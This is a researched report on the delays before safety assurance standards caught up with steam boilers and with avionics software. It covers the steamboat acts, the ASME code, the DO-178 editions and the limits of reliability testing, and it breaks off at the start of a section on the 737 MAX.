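# How long past technologies ran before safety assurance standards caught up

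## What a safety assurance standard is and how the delay before one is measured

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. It is distinct from safety itself, because a footbridge can stand for a century though nobody ever calculated its loads, and a machine with complete test records can still kill its operator. Regulators, buyers and insurers want assurance because they usually have to decide whether to approve, buy or insure a machine before it has run long enough for its record to show whether it is safe.

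An assurance standard is a published, agreed statement of the evidence a developer must produce to show that a product is safe. Makers of aircraft, industrial controls, medical devices and cars now follow such standards for their software, but all of them sold products that ran on software for years before the standards existed. Steam boilers were also in use before they had such standards, in the nineteenth century, and the delay was longer. Artificial intelligence is now in wide commercial use without a settled standard, and the earlier delays are a natural first guide to how long one may take. They can serve as a guide only if each delay is measured between the same two points, which is difficult to do.

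### What a developer has to show, and who decides

Under a typical standard, the developer first lists hazards, the ways the system could hurt someone. Each function then gets an integrity level, which sets how much assurance it needs based on the harm its failure could cause. The developer writes safety requirements, designs to them, reviews and tests the result, keeps records that tie each requirement to a test, and rechecks the affected parts whenever the design changes. Some industries also require a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Someone who did not build the system reviews all this material and can refuse to approve it.

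Boiler rules are a simpler example of a safety assurance standard. South Carolina passed a Boiler Safety Act in 2005, and North America's National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors printed the text in its bulletin that autumn. A maker must build a new boiler to a nationally recognised construction code, mark it to show that it meets the code, and register it. An inspector must then examine a high-pressure boiler every year, from the inside where possible.

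Committees of engineers, usually unpaid, write most of these documents. For example, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was then president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), proposed the society's boiler code in 1911. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had sat on a state board of boiler rules, chaired the committee. ASME describes a volunteer structure of manufacturers, users and government agencies. People with that much at stake know the subject, but they also have commercial interests. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, warned in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) that manufacturers sometimes dominate the drafting, which can lead to weak requirements or techniques whose value is more commercial than technical.

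Such a document is voluntary when the committee publishes it, but legislatures, buyers and insurers can make it binding. A legislature can do so with a single clause. Massachusetts law, as set out in the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, requires a state board to write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization". Adoption is likely because the board includes an operating engineer and representatives of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers alongside the state's inspector, according to Justia's *Board of boiler rules* (2006). A buyer can write the standard into a purchase contract, and an insurer can refuse cover without it.

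Courts can also give a standard force, but only if people sue, because a judge deciding whether a maker was negligent may use the standard to judge what a careful maker would have done. A US statute of 1838 made a steamboat boiler explosion itself evidence of the owner's negligence, but hardly anyone used it. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, attribute this partly to attitudes to lawsuits at the time and partly to the fact that owners typically had too little money to be worth suing.

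### Random and systematic failure

A random failure comes from a part wearing out or breaking. Nobody can predict which relay will burn out next, but a manufacturer that has sold a hundred thousand of them can estimate how often they fail, and an engineer can design the system to tolerate failures at that rate. If each of two pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a job, and they fail independently, the chance of both failing is 1 in 1,000,000.

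A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Software fails only in this way because, unlike the computer it runs on, it has no parts that can wear out. A backup copy of the program will fail in the same way when given the same input, so it does not protect against the mistake.

Aircraft makers tried to get round this by having separate teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In the IEEE PSES reprint, Leveson objects that engineers had developed voting to cope with random hardware failures, and that several experiments and a mathematical analysis had cast doubt on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The analysis, by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985, shows that versions fail together more often than independence predicts if some inputs are harder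 than others. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, that any team gets a hard input wrong one time in ten, and that nobody gets an easy one wrong. A single version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 1,000,000. The actual chance is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, because both versions fail only on the hard inputs. In general, the chance of a joint failure equals the square of the average failure chance plus the variance in difficulty from one input to the next, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

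Redundancy can even add faults. Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. The paper also attributes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to a mistake in the overall design, since each component did what its designers had planned.

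Software therefore needed standards of its own. An assessor cannot look up a failure rate for a program that nobody has run before, and has to judge how the developer specified, built and checked it. This evidence is indirect. Leveson complained in 1992 that nobody had scientifically established the benefits of most software engineering techniques, including some that standards already mandated. Leveson also thought integrity levels were usually just reliability levels. Reliability is the wrong target because a highly reliable system can be very dangerous if it reliably does something harmful.

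### Maturity, and the two ends of a delay

A first guidance document is often thin, so its date says little about when an industry had a workable method. A mature standard has to pass four tests:

- It covers the whole life cycle, from specification through operation and modification.
- It scales its demands with the severity of possible harm.
- It sets objectives that an outsider can check.
- Regulators or buyers across the industry accept it.

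Acceptance generally comes last because it requires convergence, which happens when one shared standard replaces differing company and national practices. Maturity here means only agreement about evidence. None of the four tests concerns whether accidents fall, so a standard could pass them all while relying on techniques that nobody has validated.

Measuring the delay requires choosing a start and an end. The date of first commercial use is the easiest to find, though early sales may be few and early uses harmless. The first use where failure can kill is closer to when assurance is needed, but dating it takes judgment. Widespread use better reflects the public's exposure, but any threshold for "widespread" is arbitrary. The end can be the first guidance, the first mature standard, or the point at which most of the industry follows the standard or an authority enforces it.

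This report mainly uses two measures of delay. The delay to first guidance is the number of years from a technology's first commercial use to the first published assurance document written for it. The delay to maturity is the number of years from first commercial use to the first mature standard. From here on, every delay runs from first commercial use unless stated otherwise.

A rival proposal measures the delay from the first documented failure. The website Failure First (2026) suggests a "Governance Lag Index" with four dates: when someone first documents a failure mode, when a non-binding framework addresses it, when a legislature acts, and when enforcement begins. One advantage is that a documented failure has a date. But the index follows one failure mode at a time, and it measures the delay before law, which may arrive without any agreed method of showing safety. It also leaves out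 the years in which people used the technology before anyone recorded a failure, so two technologies with equally late standards would get different scores if one had a documented failure earlier than the other.

### Steam boilers, about 1800 to 1915

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because he thought an explosion was too likely. Watt and Matthew Boulton's patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines that were smaller for their power and far more economical. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on 9 June 1816, when much of the *Washington*'s crew was scalded near Marietta,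 Ohio.

Proposals followed within a year but were not adopted. A committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817. In Philadelphia, a city council panel called for boiler tests and a second safety valve in a locked case, but the state legislature ignored it. The US Commissioner of Patents later counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 people killed and 2,097 injured. The historian Louis Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths over the same years. Both death tolls rest largely on newspapers and official reports, so their last digits are unreliable.

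Part of the trouble was that nobody knew why boilers burst. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in February 1830 and killed perhaps sixty people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. From 1831 to 1836, its members watched water and steam in a small boiler with glass walls and burst larger boilers in a quarry outside the city. Their experiments disproved many engineers' belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. Cold water injected into hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to a respected theory that the water would flash into explosive vapour. French law required fusible plugs that were supposed to melt and give warning, but these proved unreliable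 because steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy.

The Franklin Institute published its first report on explosions in 1836. Its recommendations included inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for safety devices and for the people in charge of them, and penalties. This makes it the best candidate for first guidance, although a case could be made for the 1817 proposals. Few steamboat engineers saw the report. Langlois and colleagues note that only 500 copies were printed, apart from serial publication in the institute's journal, and that popular understanding came only in 1849, when the Patent Office circulated 10,000 copies of long extracts.

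Congress passed an inspection act in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, but *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which would mean over 180 deaths. The act required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria, and their income came from five-dollar fees paid by the boat owners. The act required assurance without setting a standard, and it failed. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts at least 70 marine explosions and more than 600 deaths from 1841 to 1848, and nine convictions for manslaughter in ten years.

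The second Steamboat Act, of 30 August 1852, set numerical requirements for boilers. Working pressure could not exceed 110 psi, and every year an inspector had to test the boiler with water pumped to one and a half times its working pressure, or 165 psi for a boiler at the limit. Makers had to use iron plate stamped to show its quality, and government inspectors licensed the engineers and pilots. Sources disagree about the deaths that led up to the act. *The Waterways Journal* reports more than 700 in steamboat disasters over about five years, while the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 from seven boiler explosions in the last eight months before it.

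Langlois and colleagues tested whether the rate of steamboat explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers changed after each act, allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They found no effect of the 1838 act, but the rate dropped sharply after 1852. They projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles for 1853 if the earlier trend had continued, and the actual figure was 0.0022. Averaged over 1853 to 1860, the actual rate was a little over a third of the projected one. The dating is not certain, since a break placed at 1854 or 1856 also shows up in the data, though less strongly. Disasters also continued after the 1852 act. HSB, the modern name of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, puts the dead of the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 at over 1,800.

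The 1852 act also left out locomotives and every boiler on land. Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, filled some of that gap when they founded HSB on 30 June 1866. They sold insurance together with inspection, reasoning that a policy gave the owner a motive to let the inspector in and the insurer a motive to inspect properly. According to HSB's own history, the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boilers. But Brennan's *The History of the National Board* dates the standards to 1888 and their adoption by the boiler makers' trade association to 1889, more than twenty years after the company began. Meanwhile, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that HSB had recorded 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555.

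A trade association could recommend specifications to its members but could not make anyone else use them. *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903) records that the association's committee was still lobbying the federal steamboat inspectors to revise their rules in 1903. Edward Meier proposed the ASME code eight years later. By 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain, where high standards were in force, and 383 a year in the United States.

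On 20 March 1905 an old reserve boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer distrusted it but had connected it that cold morning for extra heat. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Two ASME pages, including *The True Harnessing of Steam*, date the explosion to 10 March, but this must be a mistake. HSB's journal for April 1905, reprinted online as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), gives Monday 20 March, and the 20th was a Monday. The number of injured is less certain. The National Board's account gives 150 and ASME's gives 117.

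Massachusetts set up its Board of Boiler Rules after two years of legislative work, probably in 1907, the year of a surviving Massachusetts Senate bill, *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907). ASME dates the state's law to 1909, possibly referring to a later act. Ohio followed in 1911, and manufacturers who sold across state lines faced the prospect of different rules in each state. ASME appointed its boiler code committee in September 1911 and issued the code in the spring of 1915 as the 1914 edition.

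The year 1915 is a reasonable date for that booklet's maturity as a standard, though a stricter reader could choose a date in the 1920s. ASME calls it the first comprehensive standard for the design, construction, inspection and testing of boilers, and an inspector could check its rules with a gauge and a ruler. It was weaker at matching its requirements to the possible harm. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* lists separate sections for miniature and low-pressure heating boilers only in 1922 and 1923. Acceptance also took time. Inspectors formed the National Board in 1919 to apply the code uniformly, and South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, went without one until 2005, after nineteen bills had failed.

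### How far the answer moves

The table gives the years from each of three possible starts to each of six possible ends. For high-pressure boilers, first commercial use and first use where failure can kill have the same date, because the failure of any such boiler could kill. The 1816 column follows the proposal to count from a documented failure, as applied to American steamboats. The table dates widespread use from 1840, when passenger traffic on the western rivers had reached about 498 million passenger-miles a year, up from 31 million in 1825.

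| End of the delay | From first commercial use, about 1800 | From first deadly US steamboat explosion, 1816 | From widespread use, about 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance: Franklin Institute report, 1836 | 36 | 20 | −4 |
| First effective enforcement, steamboats only, 1852 | 52 | 36 | 12 |
| Trade association's uniform specifications, 1889 | 89 | 73 | 49 |
| First strong state rules for boilers on land, 1907 | 107 | 91 | 67 |
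| Mature standard: ASME code, 1915 | 115 | 99 | 75 |
| Law in the last US state, 2005 | 205 | 189 | 165 |

The delay for boiler safety was therefore 12 years, 205 years or negative, depending on how it is measured. On the two measures defined above, it was about 36 years to first guidance and about 115 to maturity. The delay also depends on how the technology is defined. Counting from the first practical steam engines, such as Thomas Newcomen's low-pressure engine of around 1700, adds a century. Anyone who quotes a single figure for an old technology's delay has made all of these choices, whether or not they mention them.

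### Leveson's parallel, and where it is weak

Leveson's 1992 paper is the best-known attempt to predict software's future from the history of boilers, and its central claim is that people used boilers before they understood the science behind them. Engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder but understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion affected it. They fitted safety valves and fusible plugs, but explosions kept increasing because these devices were designed without knowing what caused the explosions. Designers also assumed that operators would be careful, but operators had little training and good financial reasons to override a valve, and they took most of the blame. Leveson saw the same pattern in software, where people were inventing tools faster than anyone tested whether they worked. In 2004, Leveson argued more generally that, throughout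 history, inventions have often come before the science needed to understand them, and accidents have followed until the science caught up.

The Franklin Institute's experiments fit this well, but the accident rates fit it less well. The number of explosions was rising, but traffic was rising much faster. In the series that Langlois and colleagues use, explosions on the western rivers fell from about 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.02 in 1837 and 0.006 in 1851. The early figures vary a good deal, but the decline is clear, and most of it came before the 1852 act and while the institute's report was still rare on the rivers. Much of the credit seems to belong to mechanics who made small improvements without any theory. They knew from experience that boilers with low water tended to explode, and by about 1850 many boats carried an independent pump that kept the boiler full at the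 dock. Science was not a precondition for progress, but it mattered, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules did.

Boilers are also a poor physical match for programs. They corrode and crack, so a good part of their risk is random failure, which periodic inspection can catch. They also behave continuously, so a boiler that holds 165 psi in a test will hold 110 psi the next day, with a margin left for a year's decay. Software has no such margin, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. The pressure test was probably the most useful part of the 1852 act, but it has no real counterpart in software assurance, so the comparison makes software look easier to assure than it is.

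In another respect it is too harsh. High-pressure steam arrived in countries whose governments did not regulate private machinery at all, and according to Leveson, the 1852 act created the first US agency to do so. People spent decades of the boiler delay arguing over whether the state should regulate boilers at all. Software entered aircraft and nuclear plants that already had regulators, who could demand evidence as soon as anyone worked out what to ask for. That is one good reason to expect a shorter wait than 115 years, and all four software industries did have a shorter wait.

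## Avionics software, 1970s to 1992

Aviation was the first of the four industries to agree on how to show that its software was safe. Avionics, the electronics aboard an aircraft, had mostly been analogue. An analogue autopilot compares voltages, and its makers could look for dangerous faults one part at a time. A digital autopilot runs a program, so its makers also had to worry about systematic failures.

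*Life-Critical Digital Flight Control Systems* (McWha, 1990) dates the first digital autopilots on commercial aeroplanes to the late 1970s. Some early digital equipment could already perform dangerous tasks, such as landing the DC-9 Super 80 in very poor visibility (Armstrong and McDonnell, 1980, *Advanced Digital Avionics of the DC‐9 Super 80*). Swissair received the first Super 80 in September 1980 and put it into passenger service a month later, according to Airways. Boeing's 767 entered service in September 1982 and its 757 in January 1983, both with far more digital equipment than earlier Boeings.

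The Airbus A320 went further in 1988. Its pilots move a small stick that sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. This is called fly-by-wire. Concorde's fly-by-wire system had used analogue circuits. An abstract by two Aerospatiale engineers, which the NASA Office of Logic Design reproduces, describes the A320 as the first civil aircraft with a digital fly-by-wire system.

The late 1970s are the best starting point, and this section uses 1978 in its calculations. A stricter count could start in about 1970, when airliners began carrying small digital computers for inertial navigation. But crews could usually check a computed position by other means, whereas a wrong autopilot command just above the runway left them almost no time to react.

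### Four versions of one document

RTCA, then called the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, is a US non-profit association whose committees of industry and government engineers recommend practices for aviation electronics. In May 1980 it set up Special Committee 145 to write down good practice for airborne software. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, was ready to publish its own document that October. According to the historical appendix of RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), EUROCAE held its document back and worked with RTCA on a common text. The aircraft industry therefore had a shared standard from the first edition, whereas boiler makers reached one only after a century of differing practices.

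That edition was DO-178. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dates it to November 1981. RTCA dates it to January 1982, although RTCA's own web page *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. The FAA recognised the document on 3 September 1982 in an advisory circular, a notice that tells manufacturers what the agency will accept. An applicant could use DO-178 as "a means, but not the only means" of getting software approved. Every later circular on the series has kept that formula, so the standard has never been compulsory, though a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to persuade the regulator to accept another method.

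DO-178 was a set of best practices whose intent applicants should meet, according to *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a presentation by a Boeing engineer. It set no specific objectives and gave no guidance on how to succeed. It sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, but did not discuss the software process or make clear which documents a regulator needed to see. The FAA was also still learning how to certify digital systems. Between June 1981 and July 1982, its contractors drafted a handbook of techniques that might help, published as *Validation of Digital Systems in Avionics and Flight Control Applications* (Hitt, Webb et al., 1983). The handbook's chapter on issues begins with the meaning of "verification" and "validation".

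RTCA began a revision early in 1983 and issued DO-178A in March 1985. According to Elliott, the new edition was quite different, with rigorous requirements for the software process and its records. FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics Document RTCA/DO-178A* (1986), the circular that recognised the revision, also mentions configuration management, which means controlling which version of each file belongs to which product. But many companies were producing avionics software for the first time and did not understand how to satisfy DO-178A. Elliott reports that entire projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and that authorities in different regions applied the text differently.

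The third edition, DO-178B, appeared on 1 December 1992, and RTCA calls it a complete rewrite. It sets objectives for each process, describes a way to meet them, and lists the records that show a developer has done so. Its tables show which objectives apply at each of five software levels, A to E, and which ones require a check by someone independent of the developers. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives, all of which apply at Level A.

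One Level A objective gives an idea of the detail. Testers must achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and either the wheels or the flaps are up. Three conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

- Low, with only the wheels up: alarm.
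- High, with only the wheels up: no alarm.
- Low, with neither up: no alarm.
- Low, with only the flaps up: alarm.

The first two tests isolate height, the first and third isolate the wheels, and the last two isolate the flaps. Testers have to derive the tests from the written requirements and then measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that this makes the testing thorough, forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement can reach. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so a company that proposed a different technique had trouble proving that it met the objective's intent.

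DO-178C, which RTCA dates to 2011, changed much less. Users had raised questions about DO-178B as they gained experience with it, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012). Rushby describes the new edition as essentially a series of supplements, covering newer programming styles, mathematical proof and developers' tools. None of them covers machine learning. The revision still took more than five years, and Elliott recalls that the group on object-oriented programming had made so little progress after two years that it had to bring in new people. The FAA (2013) recognised DO-178C in July 2013.

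### Whether the standard matured in 1985 or 1992

Safety assurance standards arguably caught up in 1985, with DO-178A. It covered the software process and varied its requirements by software level. It was also widely accepted. RTCA reports that aircraft manufacturers, avionics makers and certification authorities worldwide used it, or its European equivalent, as their primary source of guidelines.

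DO-178A had too few objectives that an outsider could check. If two authorities read a requirement differently, a developer cannot know in advance whether they will accept its evidence, so the project failures that Elliott describes are unsurprising. RTCA evidently saw the problem, because it told the committee for the next edition that the criteria should be "structured to support objective compliance demonstration". This led to the tables in DO-178B, which a reviewer could go through line by line, asking for the record behind each entry.

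Complaints continued after 1992. The FAA commissioned a team of outside experts to look into them, and participants at a public workshop in 1998 raised more than 200 concerns. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) condensed these into fourteen issues. The first was that FAA offices interpreted policy inconsistently, and another was that nobody could say how effective some required activities were. On the four tests, 1992 is still the better date, although these complaints could support a later date or none at all. The team warned that the workshop participants might not represent the industry, and many of the complaints concerned the cost and running of the approval process. Inconsistent interpretation also doesn't show that the list of requirements was unclear, because inspectors can apply a clear list unevenly.

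| Start of the delay | To first guidance, 1982 | To DO-178A, 1985 | To DO-178B, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital navigation computers, about 1970 | 12 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| Digital autopilots, about 1978 | 4 years | 7 years | 14 years |
| Boeing 767, 1982 | 0 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Airbus A320, 1988 | −6 years | −3 years | 4 years |

The first guidance therefore took about 4 years to arrive and mature guidance about 14, or 7 if maturity is dated to 1985. The guidance was already in its second edition when computers took over an airliner's primary controls in 1988.

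### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

DO-178B covers only software and sits under rules for the whole aircraft, which limit how often a failure may happen according to how bad it would be. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable". The FAA explains this as so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire life of all aeroplanes of one type. No single failure may cause such a condition, however rare that failure is.

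In FAA guidance, "extremely improbable" means about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby derives this figure in two ways. The first assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 conditions to prevent over those ten million hours. Each condition can therefore have a probability of at most 1 in (10,000,000 × 100), or one in a billion, per hour.

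The second derivation starts from historical accident rates. Airliners of the generation before software had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or about one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among the same 100 conditions again gives one per billion hours.

Both derivations rest on round numbers that no longer describe real fleets. Rushby notes that recent types have production runs in the thousands and fly more hours for more years. If each of 5,000 aircraft flew as many hours as one of the imaginary 100, the fleet would total about 500 million hours. With all 100 conditions exactly at the limit, the type would have about 50 catastrophic failures in its life instead of one. Real aircraft types have far fewer, so the figure is more a convention that engineers accept than a prediction.

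### Why testing cannot demonstrate it

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long a program would have to run to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The paper uses a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies of the system running side by side, the expected wait for the first failure is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it is 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten.

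A single failure is also weak statistical evidence. A test with no failures gives stronger evidence, but to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, engineers would have to run the system for about three billion hours without a failure. The program must also stay the same throughout, because a change may introduce a new mistake.

Developers fix each mistake they find, and statisticians had built "reliability growth models" to predict from past fixes how reliable a program had become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but testers could expect to wait 340,000 years for the twenty-third mistake to appear. The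 quickest of the six programs in the experiment would have needed 45,000 years.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program takes one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls take ten or more inputs every second, so this exception does not cover them. Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because showing that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates would need the same impossible tests.

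Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the same problem. They considered testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, separately and together, as they explained in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Combining the evidence supported stronger claims than any one kind could, but those claims often fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Cheap computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

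### Grading the process instead

Because nobody could measure the software's failure rate, DO-178B grades the development work. Its software levels are integrity levels, and each sets how many objectives the developer must meet. The rates and numbers of objectives below come from Rushby, and most of the examples come from Elliott.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
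|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Fuel does not reach the engines and they stop | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to some people aboard | 1 in 10,000,000 | 65 |
| C | Major | Fire-suppression gas fills a cabin where there is no fire | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | Loss of a navigation database forces a change of route | No figure given | 28 |
| E | None | An emergency beacon fails | None | 0 |

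The connection between the last two columns is not obvious. A hazardous failure (Level B) is allowed to happen a hundred times as often as a catastrophic one (Level A), but Level B has only one fewer objective. The objectives all concern whether the program is correct, and the standard does not explain why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. In Littlewood and Strigini's harsh summary of the official position, the rules demand a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove it has been achieved, and so the authorities adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people told them this was a caricature. RTCA lists three of the critics, Littlewood, Finelli and Leveson, among the members of the committee that wrote DO-178B.

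Rushby offers a way to connect the two columns, building on work by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino. A program may be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be sure of this for a given program, but an assessor can have more or less confidence in it, and more evidence of correctness should raise that confidence. Then:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails

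Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume the program is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and test until they can put the second factor, the chance that an imperfect program fails, below about 1 in 1,000. Aircraft regulators instead assume that an imperfect program will fail and rely entirely on the first factor, so Level A would have to reduce the chance of imperfection to around one in a billion.

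Rushby does not believe that it does. Several incidents involved software that had flown for far less than a billion hours, which suggests an overall failure rate of perhaps one per ten million hours, or worse. Manufacturers test whole aircraft at great length, which may keep the second factor below 1 in 1,000. Dividing the failure rate by that factor gives a chance of imperfection of about 1 in 10,000. If that is right, much of the safety came from whole-aircraft testing, for which manufacturers take no credit under DO-178B.

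Some researchers wanted stricter evidence. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that life-critical systems demand formal mathematical validation, and that designers must keep them simple enough to make it feasible. DO-178B allowed mathematical proof as an alternative method, but developers found it hard to get credit for proofs because so much of the text called specifically for tests.

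### What prompted the revisions, and the A320 accidents

According to the appendix, RTCA revised the document in 1985 to reflect experience from certifying aircraft and engines that contained software. The 1992 edition followed a formal request from the FAA in early 1989. A group that included airlines, business aviation and the airline pilots' union considered the request. The group found that software technology had advanced faster than the previous committee had foreseen, and that people interpreted some crucial parts of DO-178A differently. RTCA does not mention an accident in connection with any edition.

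Three A320s crashed while DO-178A was in force, which makes it worth asking whether the official history left anything out. On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew one low and slow over an airfield at Habsheim in eastern France, applied power too late and hit the trees beyond, killing three people. On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 hit the ground short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92. Its engines had been idling in a descent mode that did not maintain the speed the crew needed. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87. Most likely, the crew meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode that interpreted the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute.

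The first crash came before the FAA's request, and the other two happened while the committee was writing. Its members must have known about all three, but the committee's instructions don't mention them. The instructions cover topics such as software levels, development tools, off-the-shelf software and documents. The accidents also would not have given RTCA a reason to change the clauses it changed. Investigators blamed the crews' handling of the aircraft and, at Strasbourg, a confusing control panel. They did not trace any of the crashes to a coding error. Rushby notes that mode confusion often results from poor design, but software certification still did not cover it twenty years later. The crashes may have made people more anxious about computers in cockpits, but the only evidence that they shaped DO-178B is their timing.

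### The record up to 2014

By 2011 nobody had attributed a passenger airliner crash to a software error, at least among airlines operating to North American and Western European standards. Software had also prevented many deaths. Rushby credits the largest recent improvement in safety to a computerised warning system that stops crews from flying working aircraft into the ground, a kind of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

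Rushby's explanation includes several factors besides the standard. Investigators examine every accident and incident thoroughly, and the lessons go into later rules. Passenger aircraft closely resemble one another, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee has time to keep up. Only a few companies make aircraft systems, most have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus supervised their suppliers closely. The FAA also relied on approved engineers employed by the manufacturers, who knew the systems well and reviewed the work at several stages. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, and worries that companies were outsourcing software to places with no such tradition.

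Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, called the safety record "comforting and surprising". More than 22,000 jets were in service, and nobody had blamed software for the destruction of one in passenger service. But no public data showed how many defects Level A software contained or whether any particular DO-178B objective helped. In one published comparison of software for a military transport aircraft, an analyst found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. Daniels proposed having teams verify open-source software to successive levels and count the defects that each level caught. Companies wanted to drop objectives to save money, and the worry was that without data they might drop one that mattered.

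Daniels also suspected that pilots had been compensating for computer failures. When a data unit on a Boeing 777 failed near Perth in 2005 and upset the aircraft in flight, the pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally.

Rushby attributes essentially all of the failures that did occur to wrong requirements, and none to programming errors. Daniels gives the example of a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw in September 1993, nine months after DO-178B appeared. Its software held back the devices that slow the aircraft until it detected that the wheels were firmly on the ground, which took several seconds longer than usual. The program did what its requirements specified. A process that checks code against requirements will pass such a program, so Rushby saw the weak point in the step where engineers turn requirements for the aircraft into requirements for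 its software.

### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and if the pilots corrected the movement, it could start again seconds later. During development, Boeing raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

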